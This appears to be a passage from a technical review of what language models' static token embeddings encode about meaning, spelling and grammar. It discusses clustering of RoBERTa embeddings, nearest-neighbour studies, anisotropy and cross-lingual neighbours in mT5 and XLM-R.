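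If models use the information that probes find for grammar, models with better probe scores should also do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues checked this for 32 open models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), and found that the syntactic features their probes extracted did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. Their probes used contextual representations, and static embeddings are even further removed from the model's output.

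## Clusters and closest neighbours within one language

Clusters and neighbour lists, unlike probes, mainly reflect the largest differences between embeddings. Two recent studies of this kind seem to conflict on what those differences are. In one, RoBERTa's embeddings form groups such as clothing, countries and comparative adjectives. In the other, the tokens closest to "run" are mostly variants of the same word with a capital letter or an added space.

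### RoBERTa's embeddings in 200 clusters

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters with a method called k-means:

1. Choose k points in the space as starting centres (here k = 200).
2. Assign every embedding to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.
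4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Writing x for an embedding and μ(c) for the centre of cluster c, the procedure tries to minimise:

Σ over clusters c, Σ over x in c, ‖x − μ(c)‖²

K-means returns 200 clusters even for random vectors, and different starting points can give different clusters. Any evidence of structure must therefore come from what the tokens in each cluster have in common, not from the existence of clusters.

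Grindrod and Grindrod set aside 74 clusters. Of these, 59 contained only special symbols and word parts, and the others were tiny clusters for a particular word or fragment. They list 67 of the remaining clusters as clear examples of shared meaning, each with the five tokens closest to its centre. These examples show how meaning combines with grammar and spelling:

| What the tokens share | Five tokens closest to the centre |
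|---|---|
| Meaning, across word classes | smell, smelled, smells, scent, aroma |
| Meaning and word class | horrible, bizarre, ridiculous, disgusting, terrible |
| Meaning and ending | destroyed, arrested, attacked, defeated, detained |
| Inflection | smaller, bigger, better, stronger, larger |
| Meaning and a capital letter | Blue, Chocolate, Green, Black, Beer |
| Meaning and no capital letter | orange, chocolate, wooden, purple, tomato |

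Some clusters contain only adjectives, only verbs or only adverbs. One consists of words ending in "-ing", four of words in "-ed" and two of words in "-ly". The paper gives these as examples and doesn't report how many clusters contain a single word class. As with the probes for inflection, the clusters with shared endings could reflect spelling rather than grammar.

Tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space can be in different clusters. "Chocolate" and "chocolate" are in different clusters, as are "Violence" and "violence". The tokens for "John" with and without a space before it are also in different clusters.

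### Ratings of pleasantness, concreteness and other properties

In a second study, Grindrod and Grindrod tested the clusters against lists of words that people had rated for five properties. They assigned each rating to only one spelling of a word so that "Dog", "dog" and "DOG" would not be counted separately.

| Property | What it measures | Tokens with a rating | Clusters with an unusual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
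| Valence | how pleasant the word is | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | whether it refers to something perceptible | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity | whether its form resembles its meaning, as in "boom" | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | how much it is like a swear word | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age of acquisition | the age at which people learn it | 10,574 | 36 |

For each property, they grouped the ratings by their whole-number part. If p(j) is the share of all rated tokens in group j, and a cluster has m rated tokens with C(j) of them in group j, the probability of drawing that mix at random is:

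log P = log m! − Σⱼ log C(j)! + Σⱼ C(j) · log p(j)

They then drew 100,000 random sets of the same size and counted the cluster as sensitive to the property if its log P fell below the range of the random sets (p < 0.00005). At this threshold, 1,000 tests (200 clusters × five properties) should produce only 0.05 false positives on average. In the cluster around "horrible", 79% of the 340 rated words have a valence below 4, compared with 18% of all rated tokens, and the cluster's log P is −354.7.

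In total, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one property and 127 to none. The authors had set aside only 74 clusters, so at least 53 of the others showed no effect. They discount two of the six taboo results because each came from a cluster with a single rated word, and one age-of-acquisition result because it came from a cluster of word parts. They also doubt the iconicity results, which might reflect the number of syllables instead.

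Grindrod and Grindrod argue that clusters based only on syntax or word forms could not plausibly produce such results. This is convincing for valence, because "horrible" and "incredible" are both adjectives but belong to different clusters. It is less convincing for concreteness, because adverbs in "-ly" are mostly abstract and many nouns are concrete, so clusters based only on word class could pass that test. Comparing each cluster with random sets that have the same mix of word classes would remove this problem.

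The paper argues against meaning eliminativism, the philosophical view that words have no stored meaning and context supplies everything. If this view held for language models, static embeddings would be mere placeholders, or at most a record of word forms and syntax. The valence results are good evidence against this for RoBERTa. The paper also concludes that language models require a store of word meanings, but clusters can't show that. Bochkov's models learned from fixed codes that were only placeholders, although their output matrices were trained.

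### The neighbours of "run" in six models

In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Rohan Shravan looked up the five nearest neighbours of 20 English words in the input embeddings of six models, from SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The words came from four families: "run", "compute", "magnet" and nouns ending in "-tion", such as "nation".

In DeepSeek-V3, the five tokens closest to "run" are all versions of "run" with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. The lists for Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS are much the same. "Runs", "running" and "runner" are not among the five.

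To summarise all the lists, Shravan converted every token to a basic form by removing spaces and surrounding punctuation and changing capitals to small letters. The score for a word is:

score = (neighbours whose basic form differs from the word's own) / 5

"Run" therefore adds nothing to the score of "run", while "runner" adds one fifth. The six models averaged 0.54, so nearly half of the neighbours were spelling variants. Some words in the "magnet" and "compute" families consist of several tokens. Shravan represented each of these words by the average of its token embeddings, so words that share a token look alike for that reason alone. Without these two families, the average was 0.32, so about 3.4 of every five neighbours were variants.

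Random vectors scored about 1.00, the highest possible score, because their neighbours are arbitrary tokens and hardly any of the 49,000 to 262,000 tokens in these vocabularies are spelling variants of "run". An unrelated word such as "Tuesday" raises the score as much as "runner" does. The score therefore measures how much spelling variants crowd out other words, and a high score is not evidence of grammatical knowledge.

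The score also depends on the vocabulary. If only two other spellings of "creation" are single tokens, at least three of its five closest neighbours must be different words, so its score can't be below 0.6. The differences between models, from 0.45 for Gemma 3 to 0.65 for DeepSeek-V3, may partly reflect how many spelling variants each vocabulary contains.

In a separate test, Shravan trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, chose 48 words from six word families, and listed about 12 members of each family by hand. Of the words' ten nearest neighbours, 28% were on the family's list. That is hundreds of times the chance level, because 12 words, even with four spellings each, make up only about 0.1% of a 50,000-token vocabulary. The share fell to 16% after the second transformer layer, so on this measure the embeddings reflected word families better than the first layers did. Shravan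 nevertheless takes the 28% figure and the six-model results to mean that morphology does not reside in the embedding table.

### Why spelling variants lie close together

Spelling variants are a large part of most vocabularies. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, counted tokens that differ from another token only in spacing, capitals or a plural "-s". They made up 35% of the vocabulary in Llama 2, 43% in GPT-4 and 46% in Claude 2.1.

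To find out how close two tokens become when their contexts are the same, Schäfer and colleagues gave every token in a small model an exact duplicate and chose between the two at random at each occurrence in the training text. The duplicates started as unrelated random vectors and ended with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, or more for frequent tokens. The model had no information about spelling, so similar contexts alone brought them together.

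For natural variants, such as "now" and "Now", the average was only about 0.4. These tokens don't occur in quite the same contexts, and the model uses the difference. When the researchers merged singulars and plurals into one token, perplexity rose from 21.56 to 21.82. (They scored both models only on predicting the merged token, so the original model got no credit or penalty for choosing between singular and plural.)

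They then kept the merged tokens but added one extra vector, the same for every noun, to the input wherever the original text had a plural. Perplexity returned to 21.59, which is not significantly different from the original. A single shared vector therefore replaced most of what the separate plural embeddings had contributed. This is stronger evidence about grammar than a neighbour list, because it shows what the model can use. However, the rule for finding plurals was crude. It removed a final "-s" from any token with at least four characters, including verbs such as "runs".

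### Input vectors made from spelling alone

Shravan also trained a model whose input embeddings come directly from a token's bytes (for English, one byte per letter). There are 256 possible bytes, and the model uses the first 16 positions in a token, which gives 4,096 combinations of byte and position. The code for "run" has nonzero values for "r" in first place, "u" in second and "n" in third. For a token with L bytes:

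code = (1/√L) · Σ over positions p of [byte at p, position p]

Each bracket stands for a vector with a 1 for that combination and zeros elsewhere. After rescaling the code, the model multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the usual 768 numbers. Before these steps, "separate" and the misspelling "seperate" have a cosine similarity of 7/8, because seven of their eight letters match. Lowercase "run" and uppercase "RUN" have a similarity of 0, as do "nation" and "creation", because their shared ending is in different positions.

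Over three runs, the model with byte-based embeddings reached an average loss of 3.295 (perplexity 27.0), compared with 3.378 (perplexity 29.3) for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same design. Part of the gain may come from the byte-based model's separate output matrix, since the ordinary model used tied embeddings.

All tokens share one learned matrix, so training can't adjust the vector for "went" without also changing the vectors of other tokens that have the same letters in the same places. The layers therefore have to do more to recognise "went" as a past tense, but the model still predicted text slightly better.

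Making spelling easier for the model to read may be enough to explain such gains. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps each token's learned vector and adds vectors for its first 16 bytes. This improved results on standard benchmarks as well as spelling tasks.

### When all the vectors share a direction

Cosine similarity can be misleading if all of a model's embeddings lean in the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 9/10. If (3, 0, 0) is the average of all the vectors in the table, subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose similarity is 0, so the high similarity came entirely from the average.

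Shravan subtracted the mean embedding before looking for neighbours. Without this step, the average cosine similarity between two tokens was 0.45 in SmolLM2 and 0.13 in Llama 3.2, but at most 0.06 in the other four models. GPT-OSS's average was only 0.05, so its embeddings don't point in especially similar directions. Shravan singles it out as extremely anisotropic because its mean vector has a length of 22, ten times that of any other model in the study, but that length depends on the scale of the whole embedding table.

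*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2019 thought embeddings occupied a narrow cone, but by 2021 had found that the vectors spread almost evenly around a centre that had moved away from zero.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traced the shift to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. As Press and Wolf's formulas imply, each prediction pulls the output vector of the actual next token towards the last hidden vector h and pushes all the others away from it. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these updates would cancel out under plain gradient descent, and the mean output vector would never move. Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, divides each gradient by the typical size of that token's recent gradients. This enlarges the updates for rare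 tokens, so they no longer cancel out and the mean drifts.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) adds that a rare token's divisor is largest just after the token occurs and then shrinks until the token occurs again. The optimizer therefore divides the occasional pull towards h by a large number, and many of the small pushes away from h by a smaller one.

To remove the shift, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used the same divisor for all tokens. They compared the two methods in GPT-2-style models of 125 to 760 million parameters:

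| | Ordinary Adam | Shared divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean, relative to a typical embedding | 63–82% | 1–3% |
| Correlation of cosine similarity with human ratings | 0.03–0.16 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Loss, largest model with the most text | 2.68 | 2.65 |

With ordinary Adam, cosine similarity had almost no relation to human judgements of meaning, yet the models predicted text nearly as well. A poor neighbour list can therefore be due more to the similarity measure than to the model. These models were retrained, so the comparison doesn't show how much subtracting the mean from a finished embedding table would improve the match with human judgements. *Language-Independent Tokenisation Rivals Language-Specific Tokenisation for Word Similarity Prediction* (Bollegala, Kiryo and colleagues, 2020) removed the strongest direction common to all words from older GloVe vectors. For English words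 with the largest vocabulary, agreement with human ratings rose from 63.4 to 71.5, out of a maximum of 100.

Subtracting the mean would not change the RoBERTa clusters, because plain k-means uses distances between vectors, and shifting every vector by the same amount leaves these distances unchanged. But the distances depend on the vectors' lengths, which vary with word frequency. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models trained with ordinary Adam, the correlation between length and frequency was between −0.47 and −0.66. K-means may therefore separate rare words from common ones with similar meanings. Scaling all the vectors to the same length, or comparing only words of similar frequency, would reduce this effect.

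### From five neighbours to a whole cluster

The findings about the RoBERTa clusters and the neighbours of "run" are compatible because a cluster is much larger than a list of closest neighbours. If "run" has six spelling variants, they can fill a list of five neighbours but would make up only about 2% of an average RoBERTa cluster, which has 251 tokens. The two studies used different models, so a direct test would apply both methods to the same embedding table.

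One of Shravan's lists shows the change within ten neighbours. In the 124-million-parameter model, the tokens closest to "nation" are two spelling variants, followed by "world", "population", "regime", "establishment" and "child", mixed with the fragments "itution", "ation" and "avage". All the complete words are nouns, and most relate to countries or societies.

Relations of meaning may appear only in an even longer list of nearest neighbours. *Representational Capacity* repeated the well-known calculation "king" minus "man" plus "woman" on a model's token embeddings. "Queen" was among the 40 tokens nearest to the result but was not the nearest, even with tokens containing "king" or "woman" excluded.

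Very large clusters can again reflect the form of tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) grouped the output matrix of the OLMoE model into different numbers of clusters. With 10 clusters, one example contains word stems such as "analys" and "correl". With 1,000, there are topics such as economics and computing. With 5,000, one cluster contains "bee", "bees", "Honey", "hone" and "Bee", which combines spelling, inflection and meaning. These are selected examples, but they are a good reason to report results for several cluster sizes.

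Researchers also have to decide which tokens to include. For a study of meaning or inflection, it makes sense to keep one spelling of each word, so that variants don't fill the list of neighbours. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) clustered only whole words, which left 30,932 tokens for RoBERTa. This avoids using dozens of clusters for symbols and fragments, but also removes word endings, whose neighbours can show something about grammar. In Bollegala and colleagues' GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbour of "ing" was "ed", followed by verb stems such as "utiliz" and "consolidat".

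### Naming clusters before or after looking

Grindrod and Grindrod named their clusters after reading the tokens, which makes it easy to find a shared meaning in a group that grammar would explain equally well. The central tokens of their "Claims" cluster are "problems", "initiatives", "incidents", "restrictions" and "discussions", which are all plural nouns. Those of their "Commerce" cluster are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", which are all abstract nouns ending in "-tion", and only some of them have much to do with commerce. Several of the 67 clusters listed for their meaning may therefore reflect word class or inflection more than meaning.

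Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, avoided this problem by using categories that psychologists published in the 1970s. They took 1,049 items from 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, and clustered the items' static embeddings from more than 40 models. They used as many clusters as there were human categories and measured how well the two matched on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match).

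Agreement averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for the best contextual layer of each model. Names of furniture, birds and clothes are all nouns, so word class can't explain much of this agreement. Static embeddings were much worse at reflecting how typical an item is of its category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a bat, and for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

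## Translations as neighbours in mT5 and XLM-R

A multilingual model keeps tokens from many languages in one embedding table, so a token's nearest neighbours can come from its own language or from others. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) found that a token's neighbours in the XLM-R family of models mostly share its writing system, while in Google's mT5 family they come from several writing systems and are often translations of the token.

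### Writing system as a stand-in for language

Wen-Yi and Mimno compared XLM-R-XL (3.5 billion parameters) with mT5-XL (3.7 billion). Both vocabularies have about 250,000 tokens, and they share many of them. Tokens are hard to assign to one language ("war" is a noun in English and a verb in German), so Wen-Yi and Mimno sorted them by the Unicode category of most of their characters, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Hangul, numbers, punctuation or symbols.

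For each category, they trained a linear classifier to recognise its tokens from their embeddings. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For a random 1% of tokens, they also counted the categories among each token's 50 nearest neighbours.

| | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the classifiers | 99.24% | 93.32% |
| Average number of categories among 50 neighbours | 1.64 | 7.61 |

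The neighbour count misses any mixing between languages that share an alphabet, such as Swedish and Spanish. It also can't show that the neighbours are translations, because random vectors would have neighbours in many writing systems too. Wen-Yi and Mimno support that claim with examples instead. Japanese tokens do suggest that the mixing in mT5 isn't random. Those in katakana, which is often used for foreign words, have more varied neighbours than those in hiragana, which is more common for native words.

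### Separable by script but close in meaning

It may seem odd that a classifier can tell the scripts apart in mT5 with 93% accuracy when the neighbourhoods are so mixed. But a classifier, like any probe, can rely on a single direction that barely affects cosine similarity. Suppose the first two numbers of a vector reflect meaning and the third, s or −s, reflects the script:

English "when" = (1, 0, s)

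Hebrew "when" = (1, 0, −s)

English "house" = (0, 1, s)

The sign of the third number always identifies the script, however small s is. The cosine similarities are:

English "when" and Hebrew "when": (1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

English "when" and English "house": s² / (1 + s²)

If s is 0.2, the translations have a similarity of 0.92 and the two English words 0.04. If s is 2, the translations have a similarity of −0.6 and the English words 0.8. The classifier is right every time in both cases, but the nearest neighbour changes from a translation to an unrelated English word. XLM-R and mT5 could therefore encode meaning in much the same way and differ mainly in the size of the script component.

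*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022), which covers 88 languages in a smaller XLM-R, provides some evidence for this. In the middle layers, the languages occupied very similar regions once each language's average vector was subtracted. Other directions, which did not depend on the language, reflected word class. But near the input, the regions were less alike and the vectors grouped more by script. A direct test would subtract each script's average from XLM-R's token embeddings and list the neighbours again.

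Searching only the tokens of one other language would also remove the effect of the script. De Vries and Nissim's translation check, which found 85% and 89% correct matches, searched only Italian or Dutch tokens, so other English words could not appear among the neighbours. XLM-R might also do well with this restriction.

### The neighbours of "när"

The Swedish word "när" (when) shows the difference between the models most clearly. These are the neighbours that Wen-Yi and Mimno print, grouped here by type:

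| | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| "When" in other languages | when, når (Danish) | when, når, cuando (Spanish), quando (Portuguese), quand (French), כש (Hebrew) |
| Swedish function words | då (then), eftersom (since), där (where), här (here), för (for), från (from), innan (before), också (also), även (even), nästan (almost) | för, innan, att (to), hur (how) |
| Other Swedish words | två (two), första (first), är (are), stora (large), människor (people) | none |
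| Other | nær (Icelandic, closer) | nær, near, lähe (Estonian), Wenn (German, if), quan |

Most of XLM-R's neighbours are Swedish function words, which suggests that the embedding reflects both language and grammatical class. The grouping by class is loose, though, since the list includes a verb, an adjective and a noun. Frequency may also matter, because nearly all these words are very common. Twelve of the 15 Swedish words contain "å", "ä" or "ö", so they could also be close together because of their spelling or because such tokens seldom occur outside a few languages.

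The mT5 list covers about ten languages but only two writing systems, which shows how much the category count can miss. It also includes "near" and "nær", perhaps because the Swedish "nära" (near) begins with "när". If the tokeniser sometimes splits longer words after "när", the token's vector is also used for those words.

For "Nike", XLM-R's neighbours include Adidas and Puma, but also Sony, Toyota, "Mike", "Blue" and "Alex". They are alike mainly in being names or capitalised words. The mT5 neighbours are sportswear brands, "sneaker", and "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script. We can learn little about grammar from either list, because a brand name hardly changes its form.

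The best evidence of grammar in XLM-R's embeddings is the list of neighbours for "miliki", the root of a Malay verb meaning "possess". Of the 16 neighbours that Wen-Yi and Mimno translate, 13 are verbs, and most have nothing to do with possession: "register", "participate", "look", "live", "cut". They come from Malay and Swahili, two unrelated languages that both attach prefixes to verb roots. "Miliki" is also a Swahili verb root, which probably explains the mixture. The verbs differ in meaning, so their embeddings are most likely similar because they occur in the same grammatical position.

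### The same word or the same form?

Translation neighbours are weaker evidence about grammar than the verbs around "miliki", because translations usually share a word class anyway.

Some of mT5's neighbours suggest that meaning matters more than grammar. The neighbours of the singular "Comment" include the plurals "Comments", "Kommentare" and "kommentarer", as well as the singular "Kommentar". Those of the Japanese noun for "America" include the Danish and German adjectives for "American", and those of "Miliki" include the nouns "milik" (possession) and "sahip" (Turkish for "owner").

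To separate meaning from grammar, a test has to hold the word constant and vary only its form. The Italian "nuove" (new) is feminine and plural, and its Spanish counterpart is "nuevas". The test would have three steps:

1. Choose words whose forms are all single tokens in both languages.
2. Compare each Italian form only with the forms of its Spanish translation: "nuevo", "nueva", "nuevos" and "nuevas".
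3. Count how often the matching form is the closest, separately for each combination of gender and number.

Guessing would give a score of 25%. Embeddings that encoded only dictionary meaning would score about the same, even if every nearest neighbour were a correct translation. Each form should be scored separately because the most frequent one might be closest to everything. "Nuova" and "nueva" also have similar endings, so the test should include pairs of languages with different alphabets, such as Italian and Russian.

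Nobody seems to have published this test for mT5 or XLM-R, but Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, ran it on older fastText vectors. They started from published vectors, with a separate set for each language, and used a dictionary to fit a rotation from one language to the other. They then had the system choose a translation, first from the whole vocabulary and then from the forms of the correct word alone:

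| Languages | Whole vocabulary | Forms of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| French to Spanish | 47.8% | 78.0% |
| Italian to Spanish | 42.7% | 76.4% |
| Polish to Czech | 42.0% | 80.6% |
| Polish to Spanish | 36.1% | 78.1% |

These scores are far above chance, since a verb in these languages often has more than 60 forms. Static vectors can therefore match grammatical forms across languages, including the distantly related Polish and Spanish. In the harder French–Spanish test, the system translated 53.6% of plural nouns correctly, close to the 56.7% for singular nouns. It did badly on rare forms, translating only 1.5% of plural commands correctly, compared with 50.6% of infinitives. *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020) therefore translates rare forms through their dictionary form.

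Spelling must have helped, because fastText uses letter sequences, but it probably wasn't enough on its own. Vectors for forms that never occurred in the training text came entirely from spelling, and including those forms lowered the French–Spanish score from 78.0% to 47.9%. The dictionary also paired matching forms, so the rotation could learn to line up plurals with plurals. In mT5, any such match would have to arise without a dictionary.

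### Model size and possible causes

The contrast between the families doesn't depend on one particular model. On average, XLM-R-XL and the larger XLM-R-XXL share about 60 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours, while mT5 models of different sizes share 20 to 30. Because neighbours vary much more between mT5 models, a list from one of them is weaker evidence than a list from one XLM-R model.

Wen-Yi and Mimno also measured how well one table's directions match another's. The scores were about 0.99 between XLM-R models and 0.95 to 0.97 between mT5 models, compared with at most 0.27 for a random table. This measure uses only the best-matching direction, so two tables can score near 1 without being alike overall.

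They call their work descriptive and say they can't identify why the two families differ. Training objective, data and weight tying are all possible causes, but none has been isolated.

mT5 and XLM-R both learn by filling in hidden text. XLM-R is an encoder that predicts single hidden tokens in 100 languages. As *Mapping Transformer Leveraged Embeddings for Cross-Lingual Document Representation* (2024) explains, mT5 was trained on 101 languages to reconstruct runs of hidden tokens, which it generates with a separate decoder.

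Models trained to predict single hidden tokens can still align languages. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, trained small models this way on a language and an artificial copy of it. A model that had learned a task in the original language did almost as well in the copy when only the script differed, but scores for labelling word classes fell by more than 40 points when the word order differed too. Across their experiments, this transfer correlated strongly with how well the static embeddings were aligned (0.94 for judging whether one sentence follows from another). *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) also found that reversing the word order destroyed the sharing between languages, and suggests that a limited number of parameters encourages sharing. These factors may explain why alignment arises at all, but they probably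 do not explain differences between XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL, which are similar in size and cover many of the same languages.

**Data.** Text that mixes languages could pull translations together. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with two copies of English that had identical text statistics but separate tokens. They trained a model with 360 million parameters on both and compared the two embeddings of each word, on a scale where 0 is the level of random pairs:

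| Training | Similarity of matching tokens | After one linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.012 | 0.560 |
| Words from the other copy mixed into 60% of documents | 0.691 | 0.755 |
| Matching tokens started with the same vector | 0.939 | 0.960 |

With ordinary training, the model learned nearly the same arrangement of words twice, in different orientations, so "cat" in one copy was no closer to "cat" in the other than to a random word. GPT-2's frozen layers had forced the Italian vectors into the English orientation, but layers that learn two languages at once can process each in its own part of the space.

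If mT5's training text mixes languages more often than XLM-R's, that could explain mT5's translation neighbours, but nobody has shown that it does. Shared tokens are a less likely explanation because both models have many of them, although Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found in *False Friends Are Not Foes* that shared tokens bring two languages closer together in a model's middle layer.

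XLM-R probably ties its input and output embeddings, meaning it uses one table for both, while mT5 uses two. To fill a gap in a Swedish sentence, a model has to score "när" above "when" and "cuando", so output vectors need a strong language component. Input vectors need it less, because the surrounding words usually reveal the language. This fits the contrast between the two models well, but Gaber and colleagues' results limit how much tying can explain. Their 360-million-parameter model was tied, and its matching tokens still ended up close together when the text mixed the two copies. In their untied seven-billion-parameter model, the input embeddings stayed close to their random starting values, so separate tables don't guarantee translation neighbours either.

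### Newer multilingual models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the neighbour count on a recent large model. The related evidence looks more like XLM-R than mT5. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) found that sentence vectors in mGTE, a recent multilingual encoder, were completely separated by language in the first and fourth layers and mixed only in the last. Static word vectors made from the model were also separated by language until the researchers applied principal component analysis.

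In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained classifiers to identify the language of a sentence in six models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy averaged about 20% at the embeddings, which is chance for five languages, and rose by 76 points after the first layer. The embeddings may still contain information about language, because the classifiers received only the vector of each sentence's last token. If that token is the same in every sentence, its embedding can't reveal the language. The scores for one Llama-based model fit this explanation, since they were 0%, 20% or 40% for every language, as if each of five training runs had given the same answer for all sentences.

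The vocabulary also affects how well languages align. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained bilingual models and found that alignment in the early layers generally rose with the second language's share of the vocabulary. The study measured whole representations rather than neighbouring tokens.

Some developers now build translation neighbours into the embeddings from the start. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* added about 380,000 words from ten languages to OLMo 3 7B and made each word permanently share 87.5% of its embedding with an English translation. The other 512 of the embedding's 4,096 numbers are specific to that word. If two forms of a Spanish adjective have the same English translation, their embeddings can differ only in those 512 numbers.

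When the researchers left just 256 private numbers per word, translation from English fell from 37.6 to 34.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while translation into English fell only from 52.9 to 52.0. This difference would be expected if the private numbers hold grammatical information, because writing an inflected language requires choosing the right forms. But the scores did not fall steadily as the shared part grew, and several of the ten languages, such as Thai and Chinese, hardly inflect their words. Scores for Spanish and Belarusian alone, broken down by grammatical form, would be a better test.
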